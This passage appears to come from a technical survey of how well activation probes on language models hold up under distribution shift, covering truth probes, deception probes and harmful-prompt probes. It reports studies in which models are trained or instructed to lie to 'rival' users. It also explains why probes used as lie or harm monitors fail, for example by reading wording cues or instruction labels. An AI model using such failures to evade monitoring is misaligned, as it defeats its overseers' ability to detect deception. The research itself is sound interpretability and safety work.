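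Garg attributes part of the drop from the within-source scores to the style of the model that wrote the conversations. That is plausible for age and status, where classifiers refitted on Llama-2-Chat conversations reached 93% and 97%. For gender, the refitted classifier reached only 77%, so nearly all of the drop from 95% on GPT-3.5 conversations occurs because the Llama-2-Chat conversations are harder to classify.

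### Control tasks

Text-only floors test for cues in the data, but a probe may also score well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019) described an older check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They fitted probes to ELMo, an early language model, to label words by part of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and fitted the same kind of probe to these labels. Since the labels are random, the probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

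| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the nonlinear one can memorise far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4.

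Control tasks do not test what happens under a distribution shift. A probe can learn a word's random label only if the word appears in the fitting data, so Hewitt and Liang put the highest possible control accuracy at the share of test words that also appear there, plus chance on the rest. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) similarly criticises control tasks because the best model for one is a pure memoriser that guesses the most frequent label for unfamiliar words.

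Suppose that 95% of the words in the source test set occur in the fitting data but only 60% of those in the target set do, and that guessing is right 10% of the time. The highest possible control accuracy is then 95.5% on the source set and 64% on the target set. If a probe reaches both limits while its accuracy on the real task falls from 97% to 80%, its selectivity rises from 1.5 to 16 points. The probe does worse on the target set, and its selectivity rises only because more of the words there are new.

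Random labels also can't reveal a cue that predicts the real labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the target property. This is too strong. In the number comparisons, a probe that used only the number words would be almost perfect on "larger than" and at chance on new statements with random labels, so it would have high selectivity without needing a general representation of truth.

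A control designed around a particular cue can be a better comparison. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning will work when copied into another run. Earlier states work more often, so a probe could succeed by reading only the position. One control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the effect of position but removes any other link between the states and their labels. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers refitted the control probes just as they did the real ones, so the comparison tests what information can be read from the states but doesn't test whether a fitted direction can be reused.

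### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg combines a lower and an upper reference in one scale. Let T be the quantity that the probe predicts, O the simple information that the researcher wants to rule out as an explanation, and I everything in the input. For regression, the references are

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)]/Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)]/Var(T)

These are the highest R² that any predictor could reach from O and from I. A network computes its activations from the input, so no probe on them can exceed the ceiling on average. The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

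U = (score − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

Headroom shrinks if the floor rises because the simple information becomes sufficient to predict T, or if the ceiling falls because the input no longer determines T well. Either change leaves a probe less room to score above the floor, even if the network is as good as before.

Garg's main example is a small transformer that combines the results of 32 simulated studies into one estimate. It receives each study's reported effect and sampling variance σᵢ². The studies' true effects also vary, with a hidden variance τ² that the transformer has to infer from the spread of the reported effects. The correct weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), and the probe predicts the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The simple information O consists of the sampling variances alone, so beating the floor requires information about τ².

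In the shifted data, sampling variance makes up a median of 71% of the total variance instead of 31%. Garg generated the data, so he could calculate the floor and the ceiling exactly.

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom recovered, U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's R² falls by more than a third, and the loss looks worse after subtracting only the floor, which takes the score from 0.63 to 0.31. But the headroom also shrinks, from 0.81 to 0.37, mainly because noisier studies contain less information about τ². The probe recovers about the same share of the headroom, since the change from 0.78 to 0.82 is smaller than the variation between training runs. Garg concludes that the data became less informative and that the representation did not get worse.

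The value of U depends on which predictors define the ceiling. The probe scores in the table come from the best of several linear and nonlinear regressors. When Garg used linear regressors throughout, including for the floor and ceiling, U was 0.95 on the original data and 0.96 on the shifted data. The conclusion about the shift is the same, but 0.78 and 0.95 describe the same transformer on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. U also becomes unstable when the headroom is small. In the conversations with simulated users, a published probe for education was 96% accurate against a floor of 97%, which gives a U of −0.24 for a difference of about one point.

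Garg's result bears on reuse only if the probes scored on the shifted data were fitted on the original data. Garg's appendix on fitting specifies separate examples for fitting, selection and testing, but it doesn't state whether the fitting examples came from the original or the shifted data. The scores suggest a refit. With linear regressors, the probe reached 0.40 on the shifted data against an estimated ceiling of 0.41, which would be surprising for a reused probe when typical sampling variances had grown more than tenfold. If Garg did refit, the example shows that the target became harder (the second bracket of the error identity), but not whether the original probe would still work.

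The transformer's own output layer did stay fixed, and its predictions became much worse. In the largest model, the squared error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal estimator that knows τ². Some of this increase was unavoidable because τ² is harder to infer from the shifted data, but Garg did not calculate how much. The rest may have arisen because the fixed output layer failed on activations that still contained the information.

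A researcher can use the same scale to separate the two effects by scoring both probes on the shifted data. If the reused probe had an R² of 0.20 there, its U would be 0.29, compared with 0.82 for the refitted probe. Lost information in the data could not explain this difference, because both probes have the same ceiling.

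## When the fitting data do not settle what the probe reads

A floor and a ceiling help a researcher judge how much information a reused probe recovers, but not which property it reads. Suppose the source data consist of statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan". A probe that separates the true statements from the false ones might read truth, or it might read whether the city and the country belong together. Labels based on these two properties are the same for every statement in the data, but they differ for "Paris is not in France", which is false even though the city and the country belong together.

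Two candidate labels are aliased if they agree on the fitting examples. A fitting method receives only activations and labels, so it returns the same direction and intercept whichever name the researcher gives the labels. Validation on held-out source examples cannot reveal the problem, because the two labels agree there as well and the probe is equally accurate for both. More source data makes the weights more precise but does not distinguish the labels, because they also agree on every new example.

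Labels that agree on nearly all examples cause almost as much trouble. If the two labels differ on 2% of the source data, a probe that perfectly reads the wrong one still has 98% validation accuracy, which looks like an excellent result with a little label noise. The same probe gets every answer wrong on a target where the labels always differ.

### Negated statements

The best-known case is the failure of truth probes on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's small nonlinear networks on activations from LLaMA 30B. They fitted each probe on affirmative statements about several topics, then tested it on affirmative and negated statements about another topic. About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 0.5.

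| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts, affirmative | The same topic, negated | Negated, after adding related statements to the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.810 | 0.373 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.821 | 0.373 | 0.568 |
| 60 | 0.826 | 0.408 | 0.526 |

For statements about companies, the probes' accuracy on the negated versions was between 0.431 and 0.555. Five of the six accuracies were below chance, but a probe that had simply reversed its answers would have scored about 0.2 on the negated facts, so "inverted" is too strong a word for these probes.

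For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative facts themselves and 550 negated statements about companies. They found the small improvement surprising and concluded that the original probes had probably learned some feature that tracks truth only in data like the fitting set. The improvement may have been small partly because so little of the fitting data was negated. If they used all the affirmative datasets in full, the negated statements made up about 3% of the fitting data, so a probe could get every one of them wrong and still be about 97% accurate on that data.

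Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure for linear probes with a simple model of the activations. Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τp·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic and statement type. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

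The model shows what a difference-of-means probe learns from each dataset:

- Affirmative statements alone give a direction proportional to t_G + t_P.
- Negated statements alone give t_G − t_P.
- Equal numbers of both give t_G, because the contributions of t_P cancel.

If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine formula of Yang and colleagues for red and blue figures also applies here, with t_G as the shared part and t_P as the part that reverses. A probe fitted on affirmative statements therefore ranks negated statements in reverse when t_P is longer than t_G.

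Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B from all topics but one and tested them on the topic left out. The general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. A researcher with only the affirmative statements would have found that both directions separated true from false almost perfectly.

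The choice of topics causes a similar ambiguity. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the activations, a linear probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. But a probe fitted to the remaining activations for affirmative and negated city statements failed on other topics. The activations therefore also contain features that correlate with truth only within a topic, which is a reason to fit on several topics as well as both polarities.

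Even when the fitting data are balanced, probes can differ in ways that a test on similar data won't reveal. Bürger and colleagues compared plain logistic regression with their own method, which classifies each activation using only its projections onto t_G and a polarity direction. On unseen topics, the two were about equally accurate (94.6% and 93.9%). On 104 clear lies and truthful replies that the model produced in role-play scenarios, logistic regression dropped to 79%, with a standard deviation of 8 points across fits, while their method stayed at 93.8%.

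### The layer and the language model

The balance between the two directions changes with depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and reused it on negated ones. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on the kind of statement they were fitted on. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but they transferred well in the middle layers.

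Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance each of Bürger's directions explained. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and in the middle layers the general direction explained the larger share. If these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of two perpendicular directions, the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions is about −0.58 at layer 7 and 0 at layer 12. With the class means four noise units apart, as in the earlier Gaussian example, a probe fitted to affirmative statements would then have an AUROC on negated statements of 0.05 at layer 7 and 0.5 at layer 12. This rough calculation agrees with the reversal they observed in the early layers. They conclude that the two-dimensional structure at layer 12 is a transitional stage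 in the model's processing.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* disputes that the probes are at fault. Its researchers fitted probes on affirmative statements from six topics and reused them on the negated versions, counting an AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four each in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. The researchers argue that the weaker models lack a consistent truth direction, and that simple probes find one where it exists.

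An AUROC just above 0.5 is a weak criterion for success, and the comparison used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions balanced. A different layer could have changed the count for that model, so part of the apparent effect of capability may be an effect of depth. Depth alone doesn't explain every failure, though, because Levinstein and Herrmann used some of the last layers of LLaMA 30B. The two explanations are compatible, since affirmative data don't settle what the probe reads, and how strongly the layer represents each candidate influences which one the fit picks up.

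### A game with a secret bit

Negation changes wording and meaning in many ways at once. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the competing labels are known exactly. The system prompt sets an access flag to 0 or 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the flag's value, and specifies a letter code for the answer, such as L for 0 and K for 1, which changes from trial to trial. A model that plays well tells an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

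Jayabahu records four labels on every trial. The table gives their values when the flag is 1 and the code is the one above.

| Label | Meaning | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The answer the task prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 | 1 |
| Emitted | The answer the model actually gives | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

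The changing letters separate the token label from the other labels even within ally trials. Truth and action remain identical on all ally trials, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing, and they are opposites on all rival trials. This fixes the relationship between two AUROCs:

1. Fitting a probe to the truth label on ally trials and fitting one to the action label there are the same calculation, so they give the same probe and the same scores.
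2. On rival trials, the AUROC for truth is the probability that a random trial with bit 1 scores above a random trial with bit 0, with ties counted as half.
3. The prescribed answer to a rival is 0 when the bit is 1, and 1 when the bit is 0. The AUROC for action is therefore the probability that a trial with bit 0 scores above a trial with bit 1, again with ties counted as half.
4. In every such pair, one trial scores higher or the two tie, so the two AUROCs add up to exactly 1.

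A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.1 on rival trials is therefore also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.9. This follows from the labels alone, so it is not evidence about any language model. Jayabahu confirmed it to within rounding error across 751 combinations of configuration and layer, which only checks the code.

Experiments are needed to tell which of the two readings a given probe comes closer to. Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B to play the game, until it answered every evaluated rival trial falsely. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations just before the answer, fitted either on ally trials alone or on ally and rival trials together (joint fitting). The table gives their AUROCs for truth on held-out rival trials at the final layer.

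| Language model | Rival trials answered falsely | Ally-fitted probe | Jointly fitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained, mean of 3 runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, only instructed to deceive rivals | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
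| Mistral-7B, reward-trained, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The models in the last two rows learned to give rivals the same bit every time, and a constant bit is false about half the time. Their ally-fitted probes ranked rival trials mostly by the truth, even though the prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth. Aliasing can therefore allow a reversal, but it does not always produce one.

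In the reward-trained Gemma, the ally-fitted probes worked through layer 16 of 42 and began to fail around layer 24, whereas the jointly fitted probe reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there. The negation studies found the opposite order, with reversal at the early layers but not the middle ones, so no depth is safe in every case.

At the final layer of the reward-trained Gemma, the cosine between the jointly fitted probe and the ally-fitted one was 0.53, so the joint probe isn't just the ally-fitted probe with its sign changed, which would give −1. Truth equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, which makes it the exclusive-or of action and role. No weighted sum of those two labels can reproduce an exclusive-or, so the jointly fitted probe must use something else in the activations. The two probes rank rival trials in nearly opposite orders even though their cosine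 is positive, which is another reason not to judge similarity by the ordinary cosine.

### Confounds in the comparison

The ally-fitted and jointly fitted probes differ in more than aliasing. Joint fitting used 700 examples and ally fitting about 350, and only joint fitting included labelled rival trials. Jayabahu did not compare them on equal amounts of data and claims only that the bit remains linearly recoverable. Sample size probably does not explain the low scores, since an imprecise probe should score near 0.5, not near 0. It could still explain some of the difference in less extreme cases.

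The other main confound is that a probe for "truth" may read a copy of the prompt that the model has carried forward, since the prompt states the bit. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model must work out the bit from the lengths of two queues and a rule, for example that the bit is 1 if the first queue is shorter. The rule uses "more" in some prompts and "fewer" in others, so neither the lengths nor the rule alone determines the bit.

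On an instructed Gemma-2-9B, a jointly fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, well after a stated bit becomes readable. This is evidence against direct copying. However, that model deceived only 54.5% of rivals and gave allies the right answer only 73.3% of the time, and its ally-fitted probe fell no lower than 0.374. Reinforcement learning failed in three attempts to train a model to deceive reliably about an inferred bit, so the near-zero ally-fitted scores in reward-trained models come only from games in which the prompt states the bit.

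A side experiment on the inferred bit gives an unusually clear example of a shortcut. When every prompt uses the same rule, the bit coincides with which of the two quantities is larger. A probe fitted on such prompts was perfect on that task from layer 8 onwards. Jayabahu then applied it unchanged to prompts with the opposite rule, and its AUROC was 0 at layers 16 and 20. A probe refitted on the new prompts scored 1.000 from layer 16 onwards. The activations still contained the answer, but the reused probe was reading the position of the larger number.

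### Refitting a probe for each prompt

Researchers often compare prompts or training checkpoints by fitting a separate probe in each condition. If the scores differ, the model's activations may have changed in a way that matters, or the probes may have learned different readings of aliased labels. Jayabahu tested this by keeping Llama-3.1-8B's weights fixed and trying 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, in a simpler game where the model answers with the digit itself.

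One wording served as the reference. For each of the other 14, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted on ally trials in that wording with a frozen probe fitted on ally trials in the reference wording. Both are reused probes when tested on rival trials, so refitting here means refitting to the prompt wording, not to the rival data.

| | Refitted for each wording | Frozen from the reference wording |
|---|---|---|
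| AUROC for truth on rival trials | 0.080 to 1.000 | 0.875 to 1.000 |
| Score on the wording with the largest gap | 0.080 | 0.986 |
| Validation accuracy on ally trials with that wording | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last two rows matter most. Both probes were applied to the same activations from the same rival trials, so the difference between 0.080 and 0.986 must come from the probes. Perfect validation on ally trials did not reveal this difference. Someone with only the refitted score could easily have concluded that this wording made the model hide the truth.

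Differences in the model's behaviour don't explain the spread in refitted scores either. Two wordings led the model to deceive rivals at almost identical rates, 80.3% and 80.5%, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Across 12 pairs of wordings with deception rates within five percentage points, the median difference in refitted scores was 0.335. Ten of these pairs also had frozen-probe scores for both wordings, and the median difference in those scores was 0.025.

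The frozen probe's narrow range shows that one direction ranked rival trials well under every wording, but not that any frozen probe would have. The refitted probe for the reference wording scored 0.998, so Jayabahu happened to freeze a probe that tracked the truth. A probe frozen from the wording that gave 0.080 might have ranked rival trials in reverse under many other wordings, but Jayabahu did not test other reference wordings.

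Freezing the probe also failed badly in one case. Jayabahu applied a jointly fitted probe for a stated bit in the reward-trained Gemma to the inferred-bit game, where its AUROC fell to 0.282. Probes refitted on the inferred-bit game reached 1.000 by layer 24. The two kinds of score come from different subsets of trials, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much. Someone who saw only the frozen score might have concluded that the answer was missing from the activations, when only the old direction had stopped working. The result also weakens the case for calling the stated-bit direction a general truth direction.

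### How often two labels agree

Aliasing is usually partial outside such games, and its extent can be calculated without a probe. With deception probes fitted on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, the researcher wants to detect lying, but the label records the instruction. If each test case appears once with each instruction, and the deceptive instruction asks for a lie, Jayabahu shows that the two labels agree at the rate

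γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where d_honest and d_deceptive are the rates at which the model lies under each instruction. The labels agree under the honest instruction when the model tells the truth, and under the deceptive one when it lies. Llama-3.1-8B lied in 11.8% of cases under one honest instruction and in 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ was 0.785. Gemma-2-9B obeyed both instructions every time, so γ was 1 and no test on those data could have separated obeying from lying.

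Only the disagreements can settle the question, so a high γ requires a large sample. The expected number of disagreements reaches 25 at 500 trials if γ is 0.95, and at 2,500 if it is 0.99. Jayabahu had enough for two wordings of the instructions. For each, the probe was fitted on the other wordings and tested on whether it scored actual lies higher than truthful answers given under the deceptive instruction. The final-layer AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080. An instruction probe may therefore rank actual lies slightly better than chance or almost perfectly backwards, depending on the wordings used to fit and test it.

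Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoided one form of aliasing by inserting the same factual statement after both instructions. False statements therefore appear equally often under both instruction labels, so the probe can't learn falsehood from the labels. But the label always matches whether the prompt asked for deception, which would explain the false alarm on the Boeing spokesperson.

### Malicious prompts and test sets with one class

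Probes for harmful requests are similarly ambiguous, because harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different collections with different styles. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) fitted linear support vector machines to the last token's final-layer activations in seven language models. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same sources. On three new collections, they report that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, although their detailed results include drops as small as 4.2 points on one collection.

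Of the new collections, Dolly contains only harmless prompts, and HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful ones. As with the single-class datasets of David and colleagues, accuracy therefore measures only false alarms on Dolly and only missed prompts on the other two. The table converts some of the accuracies to the share of prompts flagged.

| Language model | Harmful prompts in the fit | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
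|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |

The accuracy of 0.0% means that the probe flagged none of the HarmBench prompts at its fixed threshold. A classifier that called everything harmless would also score 0.0% on HarmBench, and 100% on Dolly. The near-zero accuracies show that the probe missed harmful prompts, but they alone are not evidence that it ranks them below harmless ones. A new threshold might recover some of the missed prompts.

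The false-positive rates suggest that a new threshold wouldn't be enough. In nine of the 14 combinations of language model and harmful source, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. If harmful prompts generally scored higher, with a similar spread, shifting all scores equally could not cause this. The probe must rank the harmless prompt above the harmful one in many pairs, but Wang and colleagues report no AUROC, so we don't know how well it ranks the prompts overall.

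To find out what the probes read, Wang and colleagues first fitted naive Bayes classifiers to counts of words and short word sequences. On held-out prompts from the same sources, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%, and in many cases matched the probes. The study doesn't report their accuracy on the three new collections, so it provides no text-only baseline for judging how well the probes transfer.

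The next experiment gives stronger evidence. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in malicious prompts and kept the structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the edited prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the edited prompts to remove the original phrasing, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which use alarming words innocently, as in killing a Python process.

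Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned instructional phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. The claim about phrasing and trigger words fits the evidence well, but GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the original words, and the resulting odd phrases may still hint at the harmful version. When asked directly, three of the language models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes therefore failed because of their fitting data or the chosen activations, not because the language models could not recognise harm.

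### Interpreting scores below chance

An AUROC clearly below 0.5 means that the scores contain information about the label, but in reverse order. Flipping the sign of the ally-fitted probe would change its AUROC from 0.006 to 0.994. If the rival activations held no information about the true bit, the expected AUROC would be 0.5. A strongly reversed score is therefore evidence that the activations still contain something related to the truth, rather than a sign that the model has erased or hidden it.

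This argument works only if the score is far enough from 0.5. With 75 trials of each class, roughly the size of Jayabahu's rival test sets, a probe at chance would score between about 0.41 and 0.59 in 95% of samples. Scores also vary between fits and sampled episodes. In the simpler game, an instructed Qwen2.5-7B gave AUROCs of 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531 with three random seeds, so the first result alone would have suggested a reversal that the other two don't support.

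Below-chance accuracy is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the mix of classes in the test set. On a balanced set, a probe that always gives the same answer scores 50%, so a shifted threshold alone rarely lowers accuracy much below that. Levinstein and Herrmann's accuracy of 0.373 on negated facts therefore points to a partly reversed ordering. If the test set has only one class, however, a threshold shift alone can produce any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

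Even a strong reversal does not show what the probe reads. On rival trials, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a score that tracks the prescribed answer is the same as one that tracks the truth with its sign flipped. Refitting on rival trials alone would not resolve this, because a probe that read only the prescribed answer could still predict the truth perfectly there by learning a negative weight. In Jayabahu's game, telling the two labels apart requires data from both roles.

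The model's behaviour doesn't settle what the probe reads either. In Jayabahu's recorded configurations, whenever a model told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and deceived rivals at least 99% of the time, the final-layer ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 or less. But the probe also scored 0.015 on the instructed Gemma-2-9B, which had a deception rate of only 79.7%, and 0.970 on an instructed Mistral-7B that deceived every rival. The Mistral model told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so it was not following the game's rules.

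Published scores below chance could have several causes. Jayabahu cites a score of 0.374 that Natarajan and colleagues found for one dataset, and an average of 0.376 across four models after reinforcement learning. The standard deviation across those models was 0.261, so some may have scored above 0.5. Jayabahu did not reproduce either result and does not attribute either to aliasing. The game shows only that aliasing can produce such scores while the truth remains linearly readable.

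A linear probe can read information that the model doesn't use in its answers. Jayabahu tested for this by adding multiples of each probe's direction to the activations of the instructed Gemma at layer 32 and counting truthful answers to rivals when the bit was 1. The rate of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% with the jointly fitted direction, which read the truth better, and from 16% to 93% with the ally-fitted direction. The ally-fitted direction might have had the larger effect because it lay closer to a representation of the answer the model was about to give, but pushing activations along a direction can bias the model towards one answer whatever the direction normally represents.

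## Reading reuse, refit and joint-fit scores together

A reused probe can fail because it tracks the wrong one of two aliased labels, because the target's classes lie along a different direction, or because the target's activations contain too little information about the answer. The reuse score alone can't separate these causes. Adding the refit and joint-fit scores narrows them down, but every combination of scores still has more than one possible explanation.

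| Reuse | Refit | Joint fit | Usual reading | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The source probe still works on the target | Source and target share a shortcut, such as similar wording |
| Low | High | High | One linear probe can serve both distributions, but fitting on the source did not select it | The joint probe adds up separate directions for source and target, or it had more data |
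| Low | High | Low | The joint fit found no single linear probe for both | Too little pooled data, too strong a penalty, or one threshold for two differently centred datasets |
| Low | Low | Low on the target | The answer is absent from the target activations or not linearly readable there | Too few or unreliable target labels, or the wrong layer or token |
| High | Low | Any | The refit went wrong, because the reused probe is itself a linear readout of the target | Chance, if the target test set is small |

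Scores are "high" or "low" relative to the target's floor and ceiling, and comparing them requires the fair refit conditions set out earlier. A joint-fit score counts as high only if the probe scores high on both distributions. If most of the pooled data comes from the target, the joint probe can score high on the target but low on the source, in which case it is little more than a refit.

The third row is weaker evidence than the second. Apart from sampling error, the sum of the joint probe's two errors is at least λ, the joint error in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues. A low sum therefore proves that a single good probe exists, but the sum may be high even when one exists, because the fit failed to find it. If the joint probe is nearly perfect on the examples used to fit it but poor on held-out ones, more data could still change the result.

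### A shared feature or a sum of separate ones

The alternative explanation in the second row matters most for claims about what a network represents. A small example shows how it arises and why two fitted probes can look unrelated even when a good shared direction exists.

Suppose that true and false statements in every dataset differ by 3 standard deviations of the noise along a common feature, and by 9 along a feature that separates them only in that dataset. All these features are at right angles, and the noise is equal in all directions. A difference-of-means probe fitted on one dataset gives that dataset's own feature three times the weight of the common one, because it predicts the labels there better. Probes fitted on two different datasets have a cosine similarity of 0.1, and each has an AUROC of only 0.75 on the other's data, compared with almost 1 for a refitted probe. A probe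 that used only the common feature would score 0.98 on every dataset.

The table shows results for a difference-of-means probe fitted on several such datasets together, all balanced and of equal size. In the last two columns, the common feature is missing and only the 9-unit differences remain.

| Datasets in the fit | Common feature, dataset in the fit | Common feature, new dataset | No common feature, dataset in the fit | No common feature, new dataset |
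|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Joint fitting on nine datasets with no common feature still gives 0.98 on each, because the probe combines nine separate directions. A high joint-fit score therefore shows that one linear probe can work on every dataset in the pool, but not that the datasets share a feature. To test for a shared feature, the researcher has to leave out the target dataset and fit the probe on several others, which is the reuse protocol with a broader source.

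### Correctness probes with one source and with three

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on probes that classify answers as correct or incorrect. They gave a language model questions with prewritten correct or incorrect answers, recorded the activations at the last token, and fitted the probe in a five-dimensional subspace chosen so that activations within it vary with the labels. The only source dataset was TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The targets were SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER (a collection of claims for fact-checking). The table gives the mean AUROC over the three targets.

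| Language model | Fitted on TruthfulQA | Fitted on three datasets, target left out | Refitted on each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.677 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.501 | 0.538 | 0.704 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.509 | 0.561 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 | 0.870 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 | 0.898 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
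| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 | 0.912 |

Cho and colleagues call the middle column joint training, but they fit the probe without the dataset it is tested on. The result is therefore stronger evidence of a common feature than true joint fitting would give, since a sum of unrelated directions would score near 0.5 on a new dataset. In the five larger models, using the broader source closed between 43% and 89% of the gap between the single-source probe and the refitted one. These percentages are approximate because the refitted probes used eight dimensions instead of five.

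Part of the gain may come from the similarity between SciQ and CommonsenseQA. Both consist of multiple-choice questions, so adding one to the fit may help with the other. Three datasets can also supply more examples than one. A full source-by-target matrix with the total number of training examples capped would show how much of the improvement comes from variety. Mistral's score of 0.394 should not count as a reversal, because its transfer scores had a standard deviation of about 0.20 across random seeds.

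The GPT-2 models gained almost nothing. Their refitted probes were weak on SciQ and CommonsenseQA, scoring 0.61 to 0.69, which puts these cases close to the fourth row of the outcome table. On FEVER, the refitted probes reached 0.79 to 0.84, so the signal was readable there. Cho and colleagues point out that all their models with fewer than a billion parameters are base models and all the larger ones are instruction-tuned, so their comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of training.

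A low refit score can also come from having too few labels. On TruthfulQA, a classifier that compares each GPT-2 activation with the two class means had an AUROC of 0.60 with five labelled examples, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100, though the activations were the same each time. A researcher who stopped at five would have concluded that GPT-2 barely represents correctness. Unreliable labels can also lower the score. In the ProbeDrift experiments, using a better judge of correctness nearly doubled a refitted probe's score on medical questions.

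Cho and colleagues' most extreme result came from HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated and accurate answers that they left out of their averages. Probes fitted on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, while refitted probes scored 0.98 or 0.99. Cho and colleagues report an absolute cosine of only 0.08 between the two directions and conclude that the signal is present but lies along a different direction.

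That cosine can't explain the reversal. With equal noise in all directions, a cosine of −0.08 and a refit score of 0.99 would give the reused probe an AUROC of about 0.43, but for five of the six models in the detailed results it was between 0.18 and 0.33. The two probes' scores on HaluEval must be much more strongly related than you would expect from the ordinary cosine.

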